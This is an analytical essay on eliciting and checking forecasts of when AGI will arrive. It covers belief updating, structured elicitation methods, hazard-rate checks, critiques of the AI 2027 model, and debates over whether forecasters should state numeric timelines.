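A rational person can sometimes predict the direction in which her beliefs will move, because only the average of her possible future probabilities has to equal her present one. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely small increase.

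This rule limits how much she can expect her probability to rise. If her probability is p, and there is a chance q that it will one day be at least x times as large, the average of her future probabilities is at least q × xp. That average must equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. A forecaster who gives AGI a 2% chance by 2030 should think there is at most a one-in-five chance that her estimate will ever reach 10%. The limit is severe for very confident skeptics. One philosopher had put the risk of catastrophe at one in five million. To be consistent, he must think there is at most a one-in-10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise his estimate to 0.2%.

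The argument for raising your estimate now applies only if your future self will judge better. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate today, because she has no reason to trust the later one. This condition is the weak point when we apply the argument to AI. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self because that person will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call. People may also underreact to AI when they see it up close. A machine that would have seemed astonishing in a story can seem ordinary once it runs on the laptop at home.

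### Telling a salience effect from new evidence

One of Carlsmith's examples comes close to a pure salience effect. He read a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated village and held a Valentine's Day party, and felt himself become more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to someone building such a village. Evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio

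P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis)

If the village was almost certain to appear whether or not we live in a simulation, that ratio is close to one, and seeing the village should have barely changed the probability we assign to living in a simulation.

Forecasters could apply the same check to timelines by writing down their expectations before a new model appears. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and the next model an 80% chance of passing a certain coding test. She writes down that she would raise her AGI estimate to 32% if the model passes and lower it to 22% if it fails. The model passes, she spends an afternoon using it, and she raises her estimate to 45%. By her own earlier reckoning, the test result justifies only two points of that 15-point rise. The other 13 could come from the vividness of the afternoon, or from something the test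 didn't measure, such as how well the model notices its own mistakes.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show half of a group of forecasters a live demonstration of the model and give the other half a full written account of it. Both halves would have practically the same evidence, so if those who watched gave earlier dates on average, most of the difference would be a salience effect. As a second check, researchers could ask everyone again two months later. A salience effect should shrink as the memory fades, even though the evidence would be as strong as before.

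Even then, the forecasters who watched might be more accurate. If people normally give too little weight to a future they can't picture, a vivid demonstration could cancel out that error. Scoring both halves on short-range questions about the next year's models would show which half predicted better.

Past changes of mind are harder to sort out, but a dated record with reasons helps. The clarification from AI Futures Project includes one for each of its two main forecasters. In July 2022, Lifland's median for AGI was about 2050, earlier than before, and he noted that he had badly underestimated progress on two standard AI tests. That was an update on evidence, because his forecast had failed. In mid-2024, his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. They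 may have told him things he didn't know, or being around them may just have made early dates easier to imagine.

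## How can a timeline be elicited with less distortion?

A standard correction can make people's estimated dates less accurate, because the size and even the direction of the distortion vary from question to question. The psychologist Jon Baron makes a similar point about ranges that are too narrow. In a reply printed in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), he wrote that no mathematical fix will work consistently, but that some psychological methods might help a lot. These methods change what forecasters think about before they answer.

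For decades, decision analysts have used structured interviews to elicit probabilities. In 1975, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described an interview in which an analyst helps an expert define a quantity and think through her evidence, asks her for probabilities, and then checks them. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, gives similar instructions for groups. The steps below follow the same broad order but add a separate question about "never" and a check of hazard rates for timelines. The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly on quantities such as temperatures and football scores, so it is uncertain how much they help when used together for an event with no precedent.

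### Define the event and the deadline

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein suggested testing the definition of an event by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the whole future. If she would have to ask what you mean before answering, the definition isn't finished. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether to count job titles or workers, and whether an AI qualifies if it costs ten times as much as a person.

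The word "by" needs the same care, because "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of the year. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, in a post published no later than mid-June 2026. Suppose he wrote it in the middle of that year. If he meant the end of 2027, the 25% covers 18 months, a hazard rate of about 17% a year. If he meant the start, it covers six months, a rate of about 44% a year. The end of the year is the more natural reading, but "by December 31, 2027" would remove the doubt.

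The definition should also state any conditions the forecast assumes. In a footnote to his post, Alexander says that his dates assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Elsewhere in the post he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI reaches a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His unconditional dates should therefore be later than the ones he lists, but we can't calculate how much later because some of those pauses might come after AGI.

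### Set aside the chance of "never"

The next step is to ask how likely the event is to happen at all, and then ask for dates on the assumption that it does. Otherwise some people will include their doubt in the dates and others will leave it out, which may be part of the reason for ESPAI's gap between question formats. The analyst recovers the full timeline by multiplying:

F(t) = P(ever happens) × F(t | it happens)

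The vaccine researcher from earlier sections gives "never" a 20% probability, so she has no 90% date. If she assumes that the vaccine will arrive, her 90% date is year 24, when her overall cumulative probability reaches 72% (90% of 80%), and her 50% date is year 9. Without that assumption, her median is year 10, so the analyst must convert her answers before anyone quotes them.

This question can introduce its own distortion, because it makes "never" one of only two options. If an equal split between the two options gets the 30% weight used earlier to illustrate partition dependence, someone who believes "never" has a 5% chance will report 18.5%. Small answers are therefore worth checking against bets, as described below.

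### Ask for the extremes before the middle

Soll and Klayman (2004) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that the ranges people give for quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight are sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration requires.

Asking for each end of a range separately can help. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which people's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a single range, and 57% when they gave each end separately. Soll and Klayman suggested that two questions make people search their memories twice. But the gain does not always appear. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to predict the city's high temperature a month ahead, and their 90% ranges contained the true temperature 74% of the time with either method.

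The usual advice is to ask for both ends of the range before the median, because a forecaster who starts from her median may adjust too little in each direction. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein also had the expert explain how the outcome could fall outside her extremes. The vaccine researcher might describe a rival vaccine that wins emergency approval next year, and a discovery that rules out the whole approach. She should describe both, since imagining only an early success could shift her entire curve earlier.

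Asking for the extremes before the best guess is an easy precaution, but it isn't proven to help, and there is less evidence for it than for asking about each end separately. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, had 1,816 people predict other participants' preferences, such as the percentage who liked Christmas more than Thanksgiving. Some made their best guess before giving a 90% range or a full distribution, and others made it afterwards. The order did not change how giving a distribution affected their confidence, and best guesses were about 0.8 percentage points more accurate when they came first.

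### Ask in both formats, at separate sittings

The forecaster names dates for fixed probabilities in one sitting and gives probabilities for fixed dates in another. This lets her notice whether her answers contradict each other, a chance no ESPAI respondent had. Leaving a couple of weeks between sittings makes it harder for her to copy her earlier answers. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein kept experts from seeing their own plotted answers for a similar reason.

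A second sitting also reduces noise. If she bases each answer on a small new sample of imagined cases, a probability near 50% could vary with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, as calculated earlier. Averaging two independent answers lowers that to about 11.

At the second sitting, the analyst can also ask the forecaster how likely the event is to fall within her own range. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability of a range instead of producing one. Suppose the forecaster named 2032 as her 10% date and 2060 as her 90% date. She should say the event has an 80% chance of happening between them. If she says 60%, the analyst can widen the range and ask again until she says 80%. According to Haran and colleagues, ranges adjusted in this way are less overconfident, but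 people go back to narrow ranges the next time they produce their own, so the analyst would have to repeat the exercise for every forecast.

### Build the whole distribution

The analyst can divide all possible dates into periods and have the forecaster split 100% probability among them, instead of asking about a few points. Haran and colleagues tested this method in three experiments and calculated a 90% range from each person's distribution. The table shows how often these ranges contained the true value. If the ranges were accurate, they would have contained it 90% of the time.

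| What people estimated | People | Range given directly | Range from full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh, a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The improvement came from wider ranges, since their midpoints were no closer to the truth. In the experiment on presidents, the average range doubled from 18 years to 36.

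The method could have caused some of that widening. People saw all ten decades of the century and may have felt they should put something in each. With a 30% weight on equal shares, even someone certain of the decade would give each of the other nine 3%, and her 90% range would cover about 67 years.

Hu and Simmons tried to avoid this problem by measuring everyone's confidence in their best guess the same way. Full distributions again produced wider ranges in most of the studies that allowed the comparison. Yet across ten experiments, building a distribution usually made people more confident in their best guess, and sometimes made no difference. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They thought they had a 60% chance of being within five points, but were right 38% of the time. Fans who built a distribution first gave a chance about four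 percentage points higher than fans who didn't build one. Hu and Simmons think that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

Building distributions also seemed to be useful training. Haran and colleagues found that people who had done it gave wider ranges when later asked for them directly, 21 years on average instead of 16. Hu and Simmons ran a cleaner test and found no such effect.

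The wider ranges can still be useful, because a range may be better calibrated even if the person who produced it feels as sure as before. But its width depends partly on the periods the analyst chose. In the Washington experiment, people given twenty temperature bands gave a positive probability to more bands than people given ten, but the bands were narrower, so they covered a smaller range of temperatures overall. A forecaster can test for this by using two different sets of periods and distrusting any probability that changes a lot between them.

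Drawing a distribution can work better than typing numbers. In an online experiment, 619 adults watched 100 numbers from 1 to 10 flash past and then predicted another 100 draws from the same source. Some stacked 100 virtual balls in ten columns, while others typed the values they expected at seven positions in the ordered draws, such as the 11th and 90th smallest. The average error at those positions was 0.9 for people who stacked balls and 2.1 for people who typed. Ranges meant to cover 80% of the draws covered about 82% when people stacked balls, but only 48% when they typed.

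In *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner compared seven graphical tools with traditional questions and found that the most complicated tools took less time and gave more accurate results. However, participants had just seen the distribution they were asked to reproduce. Forecasters have no comparable experience of AGI, so a graphical tool can only help them express what they already believe.

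### Compare the answers with bets

Suppose the vaccine researcher says there is a 50% chance of a vaccine within ten years. The analyst offers her an imaginary choice between two tickets. One pays $100 if the vaccine exists by then, and the other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 50 red balls and 50 white ones. If she prefers the urn, the analyst replaces red balls with white ones until she has no preference. If that happens at 35 red balls, her choices imply a probability of 35%, and her "50%" may have meant that she had no idea.

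Observing people's choices is a useful check on the ranges they write down, because they may not act on those ranges. Hu and Simmons gave the football fans a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep or bet on their prediction being within five points. The width of fans' 90% ranges was almost unrelated to whether they bet (a correlation of −0.05), and the width of ranges calculated from their full distributions was only slightly more related (−0.11). Their stated chance of being right was a better predictor of betting, but the correlation was still weak (0.28).

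Bets on AGI have a further problem, because the forecaster may expect money to be worth less once AGI exists. Suppose she thinks AGI has probability p and that $100 would then be worth only $50 to her. The AGI ticket is worth 50p. If a share q of the balls are red, the urn ticket is worth q × (50p + 100(1 − p)), because it can pay out whether or not AGI exists. She will be unable to choose when

q = p / (2 − p)

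If p is 50%, q is 33%, so the bet makes her seem much more doubtful than she is. One remedy is to ask her to imagine that the clairvoyant looks up the answer and pays out on the winning ticket today.

### Check the hazard rates

A few dates can look reasonable individually and still imply something strange about the years between them. If a forecaster gives cumulative probabilities F(a) and F(b) for two dates n years apart, the constant yearly hazard rate that connects them is

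h = 1 − [(1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a))]^(1/n)

The table applies this to Alexander's figures of 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where "by" means by the end of the year.

| Period | Length | Chance of no AGI, start → end | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2027 | 1.5 years | 100% → 75% | 17% |
| 2028–2034 | 7 years | 75% → 50% | 5.6% |
| 2035–2045 | 11 years | 50% → 25% | 6.1% |

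Taken literally, these figures mean that the yearly chance of AGI falls by about two-thirds at the start of 2028. A smooth curve through the same points would also have to fall, though more gradually. The drop doesn't depend much on when Alexander wrote the post. If he wrote it at the start of 2026, the first rate would be 13%.

He may have chosen three plausible dates without considering the rates between them. But a drop in the hazard rate could also be reasonable. One of his arguments for later dates is a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028, which could slow progress more than he expects. To cut the rate by two-thirds, the shortage would have to have a large effect and outweigh AI speeding up AI research, which he lists as an argument for earlier dates and calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

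Uncertainty about how close AGI is can produce the same drop without any slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that current methods are nearly enough. If they are, she gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving each year, and if not, a 5% chance. Her cumulative probabilities are 24% by the end of 2027, 51% by 2034 and 72% by 2045, close to Alexander's. Her hazard rate falls because, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, current methods probably weren't nearly enough. This fits Alexander's reasons. He thinks current trends could reach human level around the early end of his schedule, and he attributes the very late dates partly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

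How a forecaster should respond to news depends on which of the two explanations applies to her. If 2028 arrives without AGI but the supply of chips is still growing quickly, a forecaster who expected a shortage should raise her hazard rate for the following years, while one who was unsure about current methods has less reason to do so.

The rise from 5.6% to 6.1% is probably not meaningful, because moving the last date from 2045 to 2047 would lower the second rate to 5.2%.

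Alexander's statement that his "modal scenario" has AGI in 2031 is harder to explain. He puts 25% on the period before 2028, so either 2027 or the rest of 2026 must have at least 12.5%. For 2031 to be the most likely single year, it would need more than that, leaving less than 12.5% for the other six years from 2028 to 2034. He could believe that 2031 is that much more likely than the years around it, but the post doesn't explain why. He may instead mean that AGI arrives in 2031 in the most typical story he can tell, even if 2031 isn't the most likely year.

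### Reconcile the answers and record the reasons

The forecaster now has several versions of one curve, and averaging them right away would hide why they disagree. Suppose the vaccine researcher's dates implied a 45% chance by year 10, but she said 30% when asked for the probability directly. Her notes may show that she thought about the leading candidate at the first sitting and about regulators at the second. Both answers are then incomplete, and she should consider the candidate and the regulators together and answer again. If she forgot at the first sitting that the event might never happen, she should correct that answer. Averaging makes sense only for differences she can't explain.

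She should also keep the original answers. If the median moved from year 9 to year 15 between sittings, a health ministry needs to see both figures to judge how much to rely on the estimate.

In the Sheffield framework, each expert first answers privately, so that nobody anchors on the first person to speak. The experts then discuss their reasons and try to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. A confident speaker can still sway that distribution, which is a good reason to publish the private answers beside it.

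A useful record includes the date, the definition, any conditions, the raw answers and the reasons for them. We can compare the drop in Alexander's hazard rate with his reasons only because he listed arguments for earlier and later dates next to his numbers.

### Draw many futures and count them

Some forecasters draw possible futures instead of asking themselves for a date or a probability. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* (June 2025), the blogger dynomight started from a graph by the research group METR of AI systems' "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Using a success rate of 80%, dynomight drew 50 curves by hand from the existing points to 2050, each a plausible future. The share of curves that have crossed a threshold by a given year is the probability of reaching it by then.

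| Threshold | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that cross by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10% date | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| 50% date | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90% date | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

The dates in each column seem to cover only the curves that cross its threshold. Only 54% of the 50 curves reach ten years by 2050, so the 90% date in the last column couldn't be 2045 if it covered all of them. The 10% date for ten years is also earlier than the one for one year, which couldn't happen if both covered the same curves, because a rising curve passes one year first. If the ten-year dates cover only the 27 curves that reach ten years, the median of all 50 falls after 2045, more than seven years later than the 2037.7 in the table. Published dates can therefore leave out the futures in which the event doesn't happen, even when the method never asks whether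 it will.

Drawing removes several other distortions. The forecaster doesn't choose between question formats and has no reason to favor round years. Her cumulative probabilities can't fall from one year to a later one, and if her beliefs have two peaks, the distribution can show both. She also has to produce 50 futures rather than the four or so that may come to mind when she answers a question.

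But those futures depend on one another, because she draws each curve while looking at the last. If she draws ten steep curves in a row, the method counts them as a 20% chance of rapid progress, whether or not she believes that. She also can't express a probability between zero and 2%. One reader pointed out that the graph's range matters too, because people could draw much the same lines on an axis that ran to 2200 and get far later dates. People's inflation forecasts similarly follow the scale they see.

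The drawing also leaves open which threshold counts as AGI. Moving the threshold from one month to ten years shifts the median from the early 2030s to after 2045, and choosing a threshold relies on intuition as much as naming a date does. A commenter in a June 2025 discussion of *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* objected to the whole exercise, arguing that we don't understand AI well enough to say what limits it.

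dynomight's defense is that a formal model is better than intuition only when we know the rules and their consequences are complicated. Climate models meet both conditions. A forecast of how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105 does not, because nobody has reliable rules for it. dynomight puts AI 2027's forecast closer to the second case, since it mostly extends a single rising line and has no separate variables for money, chips or better algorithms.

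### Move the intuition into a model

The model dynomight had in mind estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, which at first doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland put the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder at ten years, and a colleague put it at a month and a half. Each gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and about the same chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research, which shortens the wait further.

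titotal, who also criticized LEAP's question about panelists' votes, examined the shrinking doubling times in 2025. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and its median was 2035. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes requires about 36 doublings, which take 44 months on this curve. The time horizon then goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the remaining month.

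The same curve makes a large disagreement about the threshold look small. The table leaves out the adjustment for faster AI research and is based on 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Threshold | Doublings needed from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Choosing one over the other changes the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months if the doubling time shrinks.

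The 10% figure matters far more. At 5%, the time horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and at 20% it would take 22.5 months. Yet the original model included no uncertainty about the 10%, and titotal found little support for it. AI Futures Project had argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, since longer tasks may need few extra skills. titotal doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. The group also argued that an AI able to do any task would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must steepen eventually. That is a reason to expect a curve of this general kind, but it doesn't establish when the curve would steepen.

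Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but accepted several points. He agreed to drop an argument about the shrinking delay between building a model and releasing it; titotal had shown that a shrinking delay would make recent progress look faster than it was. His updated version also treats the 10% figure as uncertain. The date is sensitive to this figure because the curve is already close to vertical when the time horizon reaches the threshold. The model doesn't use the curve beyond that point, so one can defend the curve as an approximation, but that doesn't make the date less sensitive to the 10%.

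Such a model reduces some of the effects described earlier. The forecaster never names a year, so a famous title or a round number has less direct influence, and the wording of a survey question can't change her answer. But people still have to estimate the parameters, and those ranges can also be too narrow. AI Futures Project gave the initial doubling time an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. With a constant doubling time and the ten-year threshold, the ends of that range give dates more than eight years apart. A burst of rapid progress just before the forecast can also make a short doubling time seem normal, as titotal warned. Forecasters can also overrule the model's date. AI 2027's "all things considered" forecast adjusts the results by judgment to allow for politics and the economy.

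A model does let other people find such problems. titotal could trace a date to the 10% figure because AI Futures Project had published its code, and the Reddit user had to change only one number to show that the starting time horizon hardly mattered. Nobody can check a forecast this way if the forecaster gives only a median, such as 2035.

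## Do stated numbers make the judgement better or worse?

Some forecasters decline to name even a median for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended his refusal in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with several AI forecasters. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and feared that any probabilities he stated would guide him less well than his intuitions. But he conceded that his behavior seemed to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050.

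Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which compared AI systems with the human brain and arrived at a median of 2050. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power researchers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but he thought they knew far too little about the other two to derive a date. He also noted that 2050 was 30 years away, which fit Charles Platt's old generalization that AI forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future.

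A forecaster might refuse to give a number because it may leave out much of what she knows, because stating it may damage her intuition, or because publishing it may mislead other people. Numbers do lose information, but that alone doesn't justify silence. A forecaster who says "50% by 2045" can still use her intuition, and her listeners know more than if she had said nothing. The case for silence therefore depends on whether numbers harm her own judgement or other people's.

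### Does explaining a judgement spoil it?

The best-known experiments on this question asked people to explain or describe a judgement, not to put a number on it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. A second study compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. They suggest that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria.

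Agreement with experts is a questionable test of taste, though. In *Thinking Too Much*, a forum discussion of the study, one commenter pointed out that the experts may not have introspected either, in which case students who did would naturally disagree with them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons doesn't prove harm, since the new attitude may be better informed. Their case for harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences when they aren't asked for reasons. That is plausible for jam, which people can taste, but it is disputed whether anyone has a satisfactory intuition about the date of AGI.

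Basketball is a closer comparison because predictions can be checked against the results of games. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described experts to predict the eight games in one round of the US college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. Some had to list three reasons for each prediction, and others had to go by gut feeling. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to tournament betting pools, those who listed reasons were right 65.2% of the time, and those who went by gut feeling were right 70.4% of the time. Listing reasons may have made people give particular facts more weight than the teams' overall records. Or predicting games may be like riding a bicycle, which experienced people do worse when they think about it.

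Over the 16 games of the two tournaments, the difference comes to less than one game. The betting market's favorites won 78.1% of the time, so both groups would have done better to copy the market's numbers. The fans' gut feelings fell well short of the best forecast available. This comparison doesn't show that numbers helped, though, because bookmakers and bettors have other advantages.

Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, reports 19 experiments with almost 11,000 people. Those who also predicted details, such as the number of hits each baseball team would get, made worse predictions of the winner. Kelly measured this by how often people picked the betting favorite, whether or not it won. She argues that game results are too noisy to use for judging predictions unless a study covers hundreds of games. In her data, the favorite won only 57.7% of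 724 professional games.

An earlier paper, *The Devil Is in the Specificity*, by Yoon and colleagues (2013), found that people predict winners less accurately when they have to guess the score. But Yoon's team paid people different amounts for scores and winners. Kelly removed that difference in most of her experiments and ruled out fatigue and "thinking too hard" as explanations. She concludes that predicting details makes minor facts easier to recall, so people give less weight to better evidence, such as each team's win-loss record.

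Kelly's work is the closest to the task of forecasting a date, because it tests how the questions people answer affect their forecasts of real events. It suggests that a forecaster who has just predicted next year's chip sales may give them too much weight when she forecasts AGI. She could avoid this by answering the AGI question first. The finding isn't a reason to leave that question unanswered, since everyone in Kelly's experiments had to commit to a prediction.

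### Describing a face

Yudkowsky's fear resembles what psychologists call verbal overshadowing, in which putting a memory into words makes it less useful. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the design of the original 1990 experiment, in which people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Half of them then described the robber while the other half listed US states and their capitals, and everyone tried to pick him out of eight photographs. The people who had described him were 25% worse at identifying him.

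*Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. Zwaan, whose laboratory was one of them, explains in *Verbal overshadowing* (2014) that an error in the instructions put two tasks in the wrong order, so there was a second round with the order corrected. The error made it possible to compare the two orders. People who described the robber straight after the video and then did an unrelated task were 4% less likely to pick him out. Those who did the unrelated task first and described him 20 minutes after the video, just before seeing the photographs, were 16% less likely to.

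The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on timing. The larger drop came when people used their memory soon after describing it. That would fit a temporary harm, but the delay before the description could also have caused the larger drop. The kind of description may matter too. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a person sometimes helps recognition.

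Unlike a witness, who remembers details of a robber's face that she can't put into words, a forecaster has no memory of AGI's arrival. Her intuition may still contain more than she can express, such as a sense of how research projects tend to go, but nobody has shown that stating a number overwrites it. Windschitl's experiments, in which people stated numbers before making other judgements, address the question more directly, but their results were mixed. If stating a number does cause harm similar to verbal overshadowing, a forecaster could reduce it by waiting a day before consulting her intuition again.

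### What forecasting tournaments can teach

The strongest evidence for explicit probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015, gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events and saw their scores as outcomes became known. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, which included looking for base rates. The trained volunteers' forecasts were roughly 10% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers.

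However, the untrained volunteers also stated probabilities, so the comparison shows that training improves explicit forecasts, but not that explicit forecasts are better than the intuitions behind them. Numbers helped more indirectly, by making it possible to score people and show them how well calibrated they were.

Knowing a subject doesn't seem to be a good substitute for this kind of practice. The review *When expert predictions fail* (2024) concludes that social scientists forecast real societal trends no better than laypeople or simple statistical methods do. The scientists may at least have had a better sense of their limits, since they were less certain than laypeople about the predictions they made during the pandemic, according to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023).

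Some of what people learn in forecasting tournaments should help them predict events decades away. A trained forecaster will set a definite deadline, look for comparable cases and check that her probabilities add up. But she can't learn from her mistakes about AGI before it arrives, and there are no earlier AGIs she can use to estimate a base rate. An hour of training might make her timeline more coherent without making it more accurate.

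Yudkowsky proposed a partial substitute for feedback. He thought that anyone whose model was good enough to time AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character replies that a wide distribution around 2050 doesn't take much skill at timing, so it doesn't require such predictions. That is a fair defense, but it means that readers can't test the distribution against the next few years and have to decide how far to trust it from its reasoning alone.

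### Numbers that other people copy

Publishing numbers can also do harm. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who expects AGI later than many of his colleagues do, writes in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that he dislikes giving probabilities partly because they contribute to information cascades. In an information cascade, people adopt the judgements of those who spoke before them and set aside some of their own evidence.

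Suppose ten forecasters publish dates one after another. The first thinks AGI will arrive in 2035, while the evidence that each of the other nine has gathered points to 2055. Each of the nine publishes the midpoint between her own date and the average of the dates already published. The second forecaster says 2045, and the tenth says 2051. The ten published dates average 2048, but they would have averaged 2053 if each forecaster had published her own date. The first forecaster has pulled the average seven years below 2055 instead of two, and a newcomer who sees nine dates between 2045 and 2051 may take them for nine independent opinions.

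A forecaster can weaken a cascade by publishing the date she estimated before seeing anyone else's. One forum commenter, for example, usually states probabilities close to the ones he would hold if he gave no weight to other experts. Withholding numbers may help less, because people also defer to others' "actions and vibes", a problem Benson-Tilsen himself worries about. When an admired researcher drops her long-term projects, her colleagues may conclude that AGI is close, and without a number they can't tell whether she means five years or 20.

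Yudkowsky also worried that publishing a long report with many alternative calculations would give its conclusion more authority, even if the report listed all the ways it could be wrong. This could well happen, since most readers will remember the predicted date without checking the calculations.

People also repeat dates without their conditions. In his dialogue attacking confident dates, Yudkowsky has the roboticist Hans Moravec predict in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Readers objected that Moravec's book gave 2010 as the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power. By their account, Yudkowsky had turned a forecast about hardware into one about AI. Moravec expected personal computers to reach the same power about 20 years later, and machines to surpass people within about 50 years of the book.

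### What a forecaster loses by staying silent

A belief without numbers is hard to score. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style language model, scaled up to the size of a human brain and trained by the methods of the time, would level off not very far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI could say in 2021 what that level would be, because GPT-4 did not come out until 2023. Later models went well beyond GPT-4, but developers had also changed their training methods. Yudkowsky said he "mostly" suspected this outcome and gave no probability, so his critics and his defenders can both say the result supports them.

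Without stated numbers, people also can't check a belief for coherence. Benson-Tilsen did eventually give numbers, which he called "butt-numbers". He put the probability of AGI at 3% to 10% in the next 10 to 15 years and 40% to 45% in the following 45 years or so, with a median of about 2075. The higher figures add up to 55% and reach 50% after 50 to 55 years, which fits that median. The lower ones add up to only 43%, so they imply a later median. He could use this check to decide which end of his ranges he believes.

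Yudkowsky accepted that he must have an implicit distribution, because otherwise his decisions would contradict one another. But it is hard to infer someone's median from their actions. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks her safety work would do four times as much good if it arrives by then than if it arrives later. Preparing for an early arrival is then worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, and preparing for a late one is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. She should prepare for an early arrival, and an observer might wrongly conclude that her median is less than ten years away. She has to state her probabilities to separate what she expects from what she thinks is worth preparing for.

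A forecaster doesn't have to trust the numbers very far. Yudkowsky himself accepted that people may express their uncertainty as a probability distribution, as long as they admit that the numbers come from intuition and don't expect them to be very good. He also wrote that he moves his timelines a little later because events tend to take longer than he expects. He could only have learned about that error if his expectations were definite enough to turn out wrong.

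### Broad timelines

A forecaster can state a timeline without false precision by giving a wide range. In a 2026 forum post, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He thinks a narrow range is unreasonable when well-informed people have disagreed for so long, because anyone who gives one has to assume that many of those people are mistaken.

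Ord also points out that individual forecasters have wide distributions, which a single date conceals. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gave top-expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that one would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord worries that if a forecaster says "four years", most people will hear "between three and five".

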